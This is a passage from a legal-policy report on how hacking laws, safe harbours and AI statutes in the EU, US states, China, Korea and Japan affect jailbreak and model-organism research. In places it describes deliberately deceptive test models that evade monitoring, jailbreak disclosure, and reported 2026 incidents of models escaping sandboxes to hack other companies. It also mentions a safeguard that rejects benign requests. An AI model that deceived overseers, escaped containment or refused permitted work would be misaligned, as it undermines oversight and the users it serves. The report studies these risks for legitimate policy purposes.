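| Germany | 2024 draft has not become law | Draft required an intention to report the flaw, and access necessary to find it |
| UK | Proposed in 2026; apparently not yet law | A defence subject to safeguards, narrower than researchers had hoped |

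**Belgium** introduced its protection through a law on whistleblowers, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), a legal guide. The protection covers hacking, computer sabotage and some telecommunications offences, but not physical break-ins. The researcher must not intend to defraud or harm, and must send a short notice within 24 hours of discovering the flaw and a full one within 72 hours.

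The protection applies only to systems located in Belgium, and De Smedt, de France and colleagues, who wrote about Belgium for the same guide, warn that it offers no defence against prosecution under foreign law. A researcher in Brussels who attacks a chatbot on American servers may therefore gain little from it. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium also stresses that researchers are not generally exempt from liability and can lose their protection if they break its conditions.

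The rule on publication has already caused a dispute. In a talk about Belgium's rules at the hacker camp WHY2025 (2025), one of the initiators of the Dutch disclosure policy described reporting a flaw in a website and said a foreign government had threatened to revoke his permission to discuss even the existence of an abstract class of vulnerability. This is only his account, but the problem would be worse for AI because a jailbreak technique is itself a class of flaw. A centre that could forbid discussion of a technique because of one Belgian chatbot would restrict research on every other model.

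In December 2025, Portugal added Article 8-A to its cybercrime law, titled "Acts not punishable due to public interest in cybersecurity" in the translation given by Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution*. Cruz Santos (2026), in *The new Portuguese Legal Regime on Cybersecurity*, gives April 2026 as the date it took effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* reports that researchers must not act for economic advantage or violate personal data protections. The law allows normal professional pay.

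The Portuguese exemption also forbids some techniques, including phishing, social engineering and attacks that overload a service. Social engineering means tricking people into giving away access. Many jailbreaks closely resemble it, since the tester tells the chatbot a false story until it complies. The ban presumably exists to protect human employees, so it should not apply to lying to a chatbot, but a cautious tester would still want a court or the national cybersecurity centre to confirm that.

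**Germany** has debated reform for longer and achieved less. Its criminal code punishes unauthorised access to protected data and some preparations for it. Its justice ministry, the BMJ (2024), drafted a bill to separate legitimate security research from criminal conduct. The bill would have added an exemption to section 202a, the main offence, but left section 202c, on preparation, unchanged. heise online's *The new cybercriminal law* reports that the ministry reasoned the exemption would protect preparatory work too, but says a clarification would help. Critics usually cite the case of a programmer convicted after he found a password in a company's software and used it to open a customer database.

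Parliament did not adopt the bill before the election of February 2025. The industry association Bitkom asks the new government to take up the reform again in *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2025), an entry in the parliamentary lobbying register that was still current in June 2026. In August the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), Germany's society of computer scientists, complained that companies must now report vulnerabilities while criminal law prevents outsiders from doing so responsibly. Claudia Plattner, head of the federal cybersecurity agency, also wants finders protected from prosecution, according to heise online's *Hacker Paragraph*. ENISA's *CVD Policy* notes that her agency accepts anonymous reports. Anonymity makes prosecution less likely, but the finder's act remains illegal.

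The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to computers a crime in the UK. In December 2025 a minister promised a "statutory defence" for researchers who meet certain safeguards, Computer Weekly reported. In May 2026 the government included the reform in its plans for a National Security Bill. Campaigners called this a turning point, according to The Record. Later that month Jen Ellis, an independent government adviser on cyber policy, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the safe harbour researchers had hoped for.

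### Which conditions carry over to AI

The Belgian and Portuguese laws share several conditions, some of which are also in the German draft. These conditions would be a natural starting point for a law on AI research, but lawmakers wrote them for someone who finds a security flaw in a computer system.

| Condition | Jailbreaks | Findings about misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Carries over if repeated trials count as necessary | The same, with more trials |
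| Proportionality | Carries over | Carries over |
| Prompt reporting | Mostly carries over | Needs a later starting point |
| No extortion | Carries over | Carries over |
| Permission to publish | Fits badly | Fits very badly |

A rule that limits testers to what is necessary is harder to apply to AI. A security tester can prove a flaw by gaining access once, but an AI tester may need hundreds of attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves less than 1% of the time, she needs about 300 trials without a failure. A prosecutor who expects one proof of access might regard the other 299 as excessive, so a law for AI should treat the trials needed for a reliable estimate as necessary.

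Proportionality needs less adaptation. A tester can often show that a safeguard fails without obtaining the most dangerous answer, for instance by asking for forbidden information that is already in textbooks. A tester studying whether an agent sabotages its user can give the agent invented files and accounts. The Portuguese condition on personal data is harder to meet if the flaw is that a model repeats private details from its training data, because the tester can't demonstrate the flaw without seeing some of those details.

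A 24-hour reporting deadline is reasonable for a jailbreak that works reliably. But a researcher who sees a model give one evasive answer has not yet discovered a tendency to deceive. She may need weeks of experiments to rule out a badly worded prompt as the cause. If the 24 hours started with the first odd answer, developers would receive many premature reports, and careful researchers would miss the deadline. It would make more sense to start the count when the researcher has enough evidence to state the finding, with an exception for anything that puts people in immediate danger.

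The ban on extortion applies to model weaknesses just as it does to software bugs. A finder who demands money to keep a jailbreak secret is threatening the company. Accepting a reward that the company has advertised is not extortion. Portugal's broader ban on economic advantage could cause problems for a start-up that tests chatbots to promote its own monitoring product, even if it reports every flaw it finds.

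Lawmakers should be most reluctant to copy the requirement to get permission before publishing. Secrecy is justified while attackers could use a flaw and the maker is working on a fix. If no complete fix is possible, permission might never come. For many misalignment findings, the case for secrecy is weak from the start, because an attacker gains little from learning that a model flatters people or hides its mistakes. Users need to know about such behavior to protect themselves. The developer should get a short period to check the result and respond, but should not be able to block publication.

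Portugal also limits its exemption to the search for flaws that researchers did not create themselves, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research*. This limit does not affect a laboratory that plants a flaw in its own model, since it needs no exemption from hacking law to do so. The limit would exclude a researcher who breaks into a company's training data and plants a backdoor to prove that criminals could. That seems right, because she could run the same experiment on her own model.

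Even if lawmakers adapt these conditions well, a company can still close a tester's account, which is a more likely penalty for an ordinary jailbreak than prosecution.

### Project C: the report

The researcher in Project C should report the flaw to the company first, through its model safety channel if it has one. Many bug bounties exclude jailbreaks, so the company may not act on a report sent through the wrong form. If she can't find the right contact, FLARE-AI or a national coordinator may help.

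Besides the details she recorded while testing, her report should state her country, whether she used the website or an app, and how many times she tried the attack and how many times it worked. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know whether a finder has published or is about to, yet only two of the 12 systems they surveyed collected this information. She should therefore propose a publication date in her first message. The usual 90 days is a reasonable offer, and she can agree to a short extension if the company is making progress.

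If she suspects the jailbreak works on other companies' chatbots, she can run a few tests where their terms allow it, or tell those companies what she found and let them check. She should give every company the same publication date, so that one company's announcement does not expose the others.

Suppose the researcher lives in Belgium. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium says that researchers who commit no offence do not necessarily need the legal protection, and sending prompts from her own account is probably no offence. She can then report to the company in the ordinary way and has a good argument that she does not need official consent to publish. If she got into another customer's files, she would need the protection and would have to accept its restrictions. She should get legal advice before choosing, because the 24-hour deadline leaves little time to change her mind.

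A researcher should read the terms of any reward programme before she submits her report, since accepting them may oblige her to keep the flaw secret. She may accept an advertised reward, but must never make her silence depend on payment.

When the date arrives, she can publish even if the company has not replied, unless she has agreed otherwise. If the attack still works, she should describe the type of weakness, the success rate and the company's response, but leave out the working prompt and the dangerous answers. Researchers who need the prompt to check her result can ask her for it privately.

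## AI laws outside the European Union

The EU AI Act imposes broad duties but exempts research by name. Lawmakers elsewhere have mostly protected researchers by writing narrower laws. California regulates only models that take so much computing power to train that few researchers could build one. New York uses the same threshold and also exempts its universities. China's main rules on generative AI apply only when someone offers it to the public.

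Under the AI Act, the rules for a researcher's model depend largely on why she built it. In California they depend on how much computing power the model took, and in China on who can use it.

### The threshold in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident where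 a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without human oversight, or evades control.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The state attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, and large developers can already register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

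| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Universities | No exclusion | New York institutions exempt for academic AI research |
| Internal use | Regular summaries of risk assessments to the state | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
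| Protection for staff who report dangers | Yes | None in the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Illinois followed with a similar law in July 2026. Most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from 2028 large developers will have to hire independent auditors, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor.

Most model organisms fall far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Meta reported training Llama 3.3 70B, one of the AuditBench base models, on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about one sixteenth of the threshold. To reach the threshold, a laboratory would have to fine-tune the model on more than 220 trillion further tokens, whereas the AuditBench team used a few thousand conversations per behaviour.

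New York's legislators also dropped a provision that could have applied to much smaller models. The original RAISE Act covered "distilled" models, which developers train to imitate a larger one, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves them out. A researcher who trains a small model on a frontier model's answers, a common way to make a test model, therefore has no duties under the Act.

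### Who answers for a fine-tuned open model

How the law applies to someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it is less clear. California's legislators had already argued over this in 2024, when they passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September.

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" caused mass casualties or comparable harm. Under the final version, a fine-tuned copy remained the original developer's derivative unless the modifier spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations. A modifier who passed both thresholds became responsible for the result as a new model. If a university had fine-tuned a covered open model to deceive people, and a criminal had then used that version in an attack, the original developer could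 have faced a lawsuit for releasing the model without adequate precautions.

Open-source developers objected that they could not supervise copies on other people's computers, and that the maker of a general-purpose tool should not be responsible for every use of it. The bill's supporters replied that the original developer has the most money and knowledge, and can test before release how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards. A developer cannot foresee every modification, but it can expect people to fine-tune away the model's refusals, because they do so with nearly every open model.

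The rule would have made someone else responsible for safety researchers' small modifications, but it would also have given companies a reason to stop publishing the weights that researchers modify.

After the veto, a group of experts that the governor had convened recommended more transparency, and Senator Scott Wiener built its findings into SB 53, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. SB 53 has no rule on derivatives. It adds the computing power used for the original training run to that used for any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", a total that Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls cumulative compute.

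The better reading of that provision is that developers must add up all their own training, so that they cannot escape the law by dividing one large run into several small ones, but that someone who modifies a model need not count the original developer's training. Read on its own, the provision could make a university a frontier developer after an afternoon of fine-tuning if the original model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is already above the threshold. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train the model, and the university has used only a tiny fraction of it.

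This reading leads to much the same result as the EU's one-third rule. It is less secure in one respect, because the European Commission has published guidance on modifiers, while California's legislators left the point to the courts. The question will matter more as open models grow and more researchers start from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

### What a university gains from an exemption

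If a court chose the stricter reading, the University of California might count as a large frontier developer, because it takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, far more than the $500 million limit. It might then have to publish a safety framework for a student's experiment. A small non-profit in the same position would only have to publish a short transparency report when it released the model, and report critical incidents. It would not risk a fine under SB 53, because the Act's penalties apply only to large developers.

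The RAISE Act removes this problem for accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they are engaged in academic research on AI models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that SB 53 has no such exclusion. New York also exempts Empire AI, a consortium through which the state's research institutions share computing power. That exemption makes sense because a shared cluster might train a model that no single university could.

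New York's exemption depends on the type of institution and whether its work is academic research, while Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act depends on the model's purpose. A university can prove its accreditation more easily than its purpose in building a model. It also keeps New York's exemption when it publishes a model, because the exemption does not require the model to stay in-house.

The exemption leaves out many safety researchers, because independent non-profits, start-ups and researchers without an employer are not accredited universities. A university in Boston or Berlin would not qualify either, although the Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026). This has little effect for now, because the Act's threshold already keeps these groups outside its requirements.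 The exemption would become important if legislators lowered the threshold or the cost of computing fell.

### Red-teaming and internal models at large developers

The threshold does not exempt safety researchers at the companies that train frontier models, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act make three allowances for their work, or at least for its consequences.

Making a model available to a third party for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it does not count as deploying it. A company can therefore let outside red-teamers attack an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report. A "primary" purpose is easier to show than the "sole" purpose required by Article 2(6) of the EU Act, so the exception still applies if an evaluator also writes a paper about the model.

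Both states also exclude deliberate tests from one type of reportable incident. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception happened in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without that exclusion, a company that trained a frontier model to deceive its overseers as an experiment might have to report the resulting deception.

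The exclusion is sensibly limited to behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit. Suppose the safety team builds a model that hides its mistakes, and an engineer later uses it to write software. If the model then disables the company's monitoring, the company may have to report the incident.

The definition of an incident is otherwise narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Neither state's definition seems to cover the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in summer 2026, unless the models deceived their own developers in a way that met the other conditions or the damage passed $1 billion.

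The American laws are clearer than the EU Act about models that a company keeps to itself. In California and New York, a large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months. A developer in California can change this schedule by proposing another reasonable one in writing, but in New York the state's office must agree to the change.

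These rules apply to a company's deliberately misaligned test model if it is a frontier model. The company needs no approval for the research and can keep it confidential, because both states restrict access to the summaries and exempt them from public-records requests.

### Staff who report dangers

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, a description that fits many company red-teamers. Their employer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

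If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, she can recover her lawyer's fees. The protection covers reports of dangers from any of the company's general-purpose models, even those below the frontier threshold, so reporting a worrying result in a small test model could qualify.

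The whistleblower protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not cover social media posts or protect outside testers, who are not employees. Illinois and Connecticut have adopted similar protections, according to WSGR Data Advisor, and Connecticut's ban on retaliation began on 1 October 2026. The amended RAISE Act has no such section, so staff in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

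### Has the federal government displaced the state laws?

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. The Trump administration has tried for a year to use pre-emption against state AI laws, but as of early December 2026 it has not displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute. The executive order, issued in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but it cannot repeal those laws.

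The task force's one clear success was in Colorado, which had passed a broader AI law in 2024. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on 9 April 2026 and the Justice Department joined two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later. The governor signed a narrower replacement in May. No court had decided the merits by then, so the case is weak evidence of whether SB 53 would survive a challenge. In July, WSGR Data Advisor reported no known federal challenge to California's or New York's law and described Illinois's law as more exposed because of its audit provisions.

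Congress could settle the matter with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from a Republican and a Democrat that would put the most advanced models under federal oversight. The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In November, Trahan instead proposed a federal minimum that would let states keep laws that protect the public more strongly. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the House referred the bill to committees on 23 July. If Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

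Either outcome would hardly affect a university researcher with a small deceptive model, because the state laws impose no duties on her. Company staff have more at stake. Broadband Breakfast lists risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting as the three areas the bill would pre-empt. Protection against retaliation is not among them, so California's protection would probably survive.

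### China's exclusion for work the public cannot use

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering these services to the mainland public. The regulator's April 2023 draft did not expressly exclude them.

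The exclusion does not require a scientific purpose. A company can train a deceptive model to improve its next product and still rely on the exclusion, which would be difficult under Article 2(6) of the EU Act. It can also keep using the model internally without a time limit, because the exclusion does not end on first use, whereas the EU's pre-market exemption may end then.

Once a laboratory opens a chatbot to the public, it must take effective measures to make the output more accurate and reliable, which is hard to reconcile with a chatbot meant to lie. The laboratory must also stop any illegal content it finds, correct the model and report the matter. Providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment and must file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

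The Measures cover services offered through a programming interface but have no express rule on downloadable weights. A laboratory that only uploads the weights can reasonably argue that it is not providing a service. Relying on that argument would be unwise for a model trained to produce political content that China bans.

Later rules have left the exclusion largely intact. Labelling rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 require online services to mark AI-generated content. They also forbid anyone from maliciously removing the labels, so researchers who test whether a watermark survives editing should document their purpose. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening safety supervision. It does not create a general licence for deliberately misaligned test models or require anyone to register them.

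Research ethics rules are a bigger constraint on in-house work. Since December 2023, universities, institutes and companies in China have had to submit certain research to an ethics committee. Some projects, including the development of models able to mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes, also need a second review by outside experts. A deliberately misaligned test model that persuades people to change their political views might meet that description, even if only a few researchers can use it, but one that writes insecure code is unlikely to.

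### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It exempts AI for national defence and security but has no general exemption for scientific research. Most of its duties fall on AI businesses, which include those that develop AI and provide it to others. A university that keeps a test model on its own servers probably has no duties, because it does not provide the model to anyone. If it puts the model online for free, the question is whether it is carrying on a business in the AI industry, which is similar to the European question about commercial activity.

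If the university counts as a business, it must tell users that they are dealing with generative AI and label the output. Separate safety duties apply to systems that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train and meet further criteria. South Korea thus combines a rule about supply with a threshold like California's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The missing exemption therefore matters less than in the EU, where a mistake could cost millions.

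Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI research and use, fully in force since that September, needs no research exemption because it has no penalties. Under the law, research institutions should try to carry out AI research, spread the results and cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then offer guidance and advice.

That makes Japan an easy place to build a model organism as far as AI law is concerned. But the AI law gives a researcher no defence against accusations under other statutes, such as Japan's ban on unauthorised computer access. The same is true in California, where the rules on hacking and copyright apply to a model of any size.

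### The projects in each place

The table shows how the law in each place would apply to three of the projects if they were carried out there: the university's in-house deceptive model (A), its published weights and demo (B), and the company's tests of its own agent (D). It assumes the company built the agent on somebody else's model.

| Law | Project A | Project B | Project D |
|---|---|---|---|
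| EU AI Act | Exempt as scientific research | Weights probably free of duties; demo has transparency duties | Simulation exempt; real accounts not exempt |
| California, SB 53 | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | No duties, and the university is exempt anyway | The same | No duties |
| Illinois | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| China, 2023 Measures | Excluded; ethics review possible | Demo covered; weights alone unclear | Excluded in the simulation, and probably on real accounts while only staff use the agent |
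| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Probably no duties | Notices and labels if the university counts as an AI business | None in the simulation; a notice may be necessary once customers deal with the agent |
| Japan, 2025 law | No enforceable duties | No enforceable duties | No enforceable duties |

If the company in Project D were itself a large frontier developer, the American rows would change. The company would have to cover internal use in its safety framework, send the state its risk summaries and publish a report when it released the model. It could still run both stages of the test without asking permission.

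### Which design gives the most certainty

A compute threshold gives a model-organism researcher the most certainty. She can calculate whether her model falls below it before she starts, and the answer stays the same if a company joins the project, a demo goes online or the findings end up in a product. Any of those events could affect whether she is exempt under EU law. The Chinese exclusion is almost as predictable for in-house work, and better for companies, but it stops applying once there is a public demo.

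Part of this certainty exists because the threshold laws require little of anyone. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require a few rich companies to disclose what they do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The EU also wanted to regulate exam-scoring and hiring tools, many of which run on small models, so it could not have used a compute threshold to protect all researchers without giving up much of the Act.

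The threshold may also change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, which should discourage it from proposing a vague test of dangerousness.

A threshold leaves every model below it unregulated, however dangerous. Someone could fine-tune a small model to give expert help with a pathogen and have no duties under SB 53. Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones. In SB 53's findings, the legislature accepts that such models may need further legislation.

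China's Measures leave a different gap, because a company could run a very capable model internally for years without offering it to the public. The American laws cover such internal use. An express exemption can apply to models of any size, so its conditions determine what goes unregulated. New York's exemption has no security conditions. If a university in the state trained a frontier-scale model to deceive people, the RAISE Act would not require the university to secure the weights or report an escape.

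## Whether the law deters research, and how wide an exemption should be

An exemption without security conditions, like New York's, exposes the public to risk. That risk may be worth taking if strict rules would otherwise stop valuable research, but not if the research would happen anyway. Nobody can count the projects that researchers drop for fear of the law, because dropped projects don't produce papers. The evidence of deterrence is therefore indirect, and the most concrete of it concerns companies, not regulators.

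### Bans, closures and one government order

The AI Act's main penalties are so recent that regulators have hardly had time to apply them to researchers. Wernick and Meding, who think the Act threatens research, describe no case of a regulator pursuing a researcher, and they call research organisations "an unlikely enforcement priority".

Companies act much faster. In October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known online as @log4j, citing "cyber abuse". He had used its models to help him reverse-engineer the software on his own Samsung television, which means working out how it functions from the finished product. He lost access to about $500 in credit. *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that an OpenAI researcher wrote publicly that most such blocks were accidents, because the boundary is hard to draw.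 The researcher added that the company's coding tool had never prohibited reverse engineering. Eleven days after the ban, OpenAI restored the account and apologised.

This is good evidence that a company can punish legitimate research by mistake, but weaker evidence about red-teaming, because the researcher was using a model to study a television, not attacking the model. He also had an audience, which may be why OpenAI reconsidered his case. A doctoral student without followers might have waited longer or given up, and no journalist would have heard of her. News reports therefore can't show how often companies ban researchers, and they probably overstate how often bans end in an apology.

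Some places where people share attacks have also closed. In December 2025 Reddit shut a forum on jailbreaking ChatGPT with more than 229,000 users, while X was changing its rules to make jailbreaking punishable, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Most members were presumably hobbyists, but safety researchers also lose a way to see which attacks ordinary people try.

A government has also reacted to a report of a weakness, though it acted against the developer. According to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, the United States put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in June 2026, at least partly because of a report that users could bypass their safeguards. Anthropic had to suspend Fable's public release for about two weeks. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026)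 adds that Anthropic then installed a safeguard that the company said would reject some "benign requests".

Because one report of a jailbreak can help take a product off the market, developers now have a powerful reason to fix jailbreaks and an equally powerful reason to prefer that outside red-teamers don't look for them.

### What researchers say when asked

The best-known figure on researchers' fear of legal action comes from software security. In September 2015 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, brought together companies, researchers and civil liberties groups to discuss how people report software flaws. One of the working groups then surveyed 414 security researchers online, about half of them in the United States. NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports that 60% cited the threat of legal action as a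 reason they might not work with a software maker to disclose a flaw.

Campaigners could easily read too much into that number. In the same survey, 92% of researchers said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 52% of respondents saw a legal threat and normally used coordinated disclosure anyway. Only 4% typically told nobody about the flaws they found. The working group concluded that fear of legal action was not a barrier in itself, but might push researchers away from their usual way of disclosing flaws.

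Poor communication seems to have done at least as much damage. More than a quarter of the researchers had published a flaw because the maker missed a deadline, and 54% had found an attempt at coordination frustrating. Only 15% expected payment, while 70% expected regular updates on the bug.

The working group found its respondents through the press, social media, industry associations and personal contacts, and it warned that most of them would already know about disclosure. Somebody who had left security research after a lawyer's letter would probably not have seen the survey, but people with a grievance may have been keener to answer it. The questions dealt with reporting flaws, so the answers cannot show how many people decided never to look for them. The survey also predates the Justice Department's 2022 policy and the Belgian and Portuguese laws, so the fear may have eased since.

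The evidence on AI researchers is thinner and consists mainly of testimony. The 2024 review of company policies drew on informal conversations among colleagues. The Thorn engineer said that his team would do more red-teaming if the law on abuse images were clearer. His testimony is stronger than most because he described specific work that his team was not doing, but his problem was criminal law, so his account is little evidence of whether the AI Act deters anyone.

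Copyright law offers a closer parallel to an unclear exemption. An EU directive lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining if they have "lawful access" to them. In the interviews behind ILP Lab's *Strengthening research TDM for the AI-era*, research organisations, cultural institutions, publishers and other experts were unsure whether a subscription or a freely readable web page counts as lawful access. Senftleben, Szkalej and colleagues, in *Towards a European Research Freedom Act*, conclude from empirical data that access barriers, restrictions on use and differences between national rules impede researchers in the EU.

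This supports the view that a vague condition can unsettle even the institutions an exemption is meant for. But the interviewees were not neutral, because the study looked ahead to the directive's 2026 revision and any who wanted the law changed had a reason to call it unclear.

### What happened under the GDPR

Wernick and Meding estimate that the probability that the AI Act will influence research "could be higher than 50%". They base this on the GDPR, which caused difficulties for biomedical research that took years to become visible. They cite later studies of the GDPR's effects on cancer research, data science and clinical settings. In the clinical study, only about a sixth of doctors called themselves "very familiar" with the GDPR's provisions well after it had passed. Wernick and Meding expect the AI Act to be even harder to learn because its duties start at different times.

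Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, make the same comparison but are more pessimistic. The GDPR lets scientists reuse personal data in ways it would otherwise restrict, if they adopt safeguards such as anonymisation. They argue that in practice these safeguards became bureaucratic hurdles, especially for smaller institutions and in sensitive fields such as health. They fear that the AI Act will lead to "compliance-driven research", in which scientists choose projects because they are legally safe.

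The estimate is a judgement, not a calculation. It is also modest, because the Act would "influence" research even if a few university lawyers delayed a few uploads. Doctors who have never read a rule can't be deterred by it, so the figure for doctors measures knowledge of the law rather than lost research.

The analogy with the GDPR also fails for in-house research. Medical researchers can hardly avoid personal data, so the GDPR applies to them even when they work alone. The AI Act excludes most in-house science, and researchers who create a typical model organism do not become providers of a general-purpose model. The analogy fits publication better, because an institution's lawyers may have to approve a release, and Wernick and Meding expect them to err on the side of caution even where publishing would break no rules.

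Uncertainty about the law probably deters some people from research and exposes others to legal risk. A legal department that has read the Act may forbid a harmless upload, while a student who hasn't may open a public demo without knowing that it brings transparency duties. Even specialists can miss a rule. Bizzaro and Napolitano write that the thresholds for people who fine-tune general-purpose models "remain undefined", but the Commission guidelines they cite as their source contain one, the one-third rule.

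### The case for keeping the exemption narrow

Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, raised the main objection to a generous exemption while the Act was still a draft. Modern research involves many disciplines and both public and private bodies. In her view, a law that ignores this invites regulatory arbitrage, in which organisations arrange their work to fall under the lightest rules. Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), which announces a seminar on her paper, says she looked for gaps that public or private actors could use "as a shield to avoid compliance".

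Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, take up her concern and look for weaknesses in the finished Act as a red team would in a model. They look for what they call "avoision", conduct that saves money by obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The savings could be large, since they cite estimates that compliance may cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and increase development costs by up to 17%.

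In their main scenario for Article 2(6), a company moves commercial work into a research unit. It publishes nothing, or leaves out the code and documentation others would need to repeat the work. Some of the results later "leak" into products, and managers deliberately avoid asking how. Companies have already used research-only datasets commercially. A company could exploit the open-source exemptions by releasing weights without safety filters or proper documentation, or by releasing a model that few others can afford to run.

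*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) describes further ways to disguise a real-world test as laboratory work. A developer could feed small amounts of live data into a supposed simulation. It could also split a diagnostic tool into several systems, get approval to test one on patients, and use that one to supply data to the others, which would officially remain in the laboratory.

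The evidence that the exemptions are abused is about as thin as the evidence that the law deters research. Yew and colleagues concede that little avoision of the Act has been documented so far, and Meszaros and colleagues call their scenarios hypothetical and think them unlikely to succeed. The historical examples are mixed. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research, which is an uncomfortable precedent for a law that lets laboratories decide for themselves whether they qualify. But when several defendants in American patent cases tried to pass off commercial activities as experiments, the courts rejected the argument.

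Some of the harms that Yew and colleagues describe have little to do with safety. They worry that companies will use exempt research to hoard talented scientists and patents. Narrowing the exemption in Article 2(6) would do little to prevent this, since companies can hoard both without the exemption.

Colonna also thinks it would be inequitable for organisations to claim the exemption and keep their results secret. That demand is reasonable for most science, but it needs a limit for model organisms, because a laboratory that has planted a dangerous behaviour in a very capable model should be free to publish what it learned without releasing the weights.

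### What if a test model gets out?

The strongest safety argument for a narrow exemption is that a misaligned test model may escape containment. The nearest evidence comes from the incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had reduced their safeguards for the test. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped a sandbox, reached the internet and used a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's systems. Security researchers told reporters that companies that remove safeguards could do more to secure their sandboxes.

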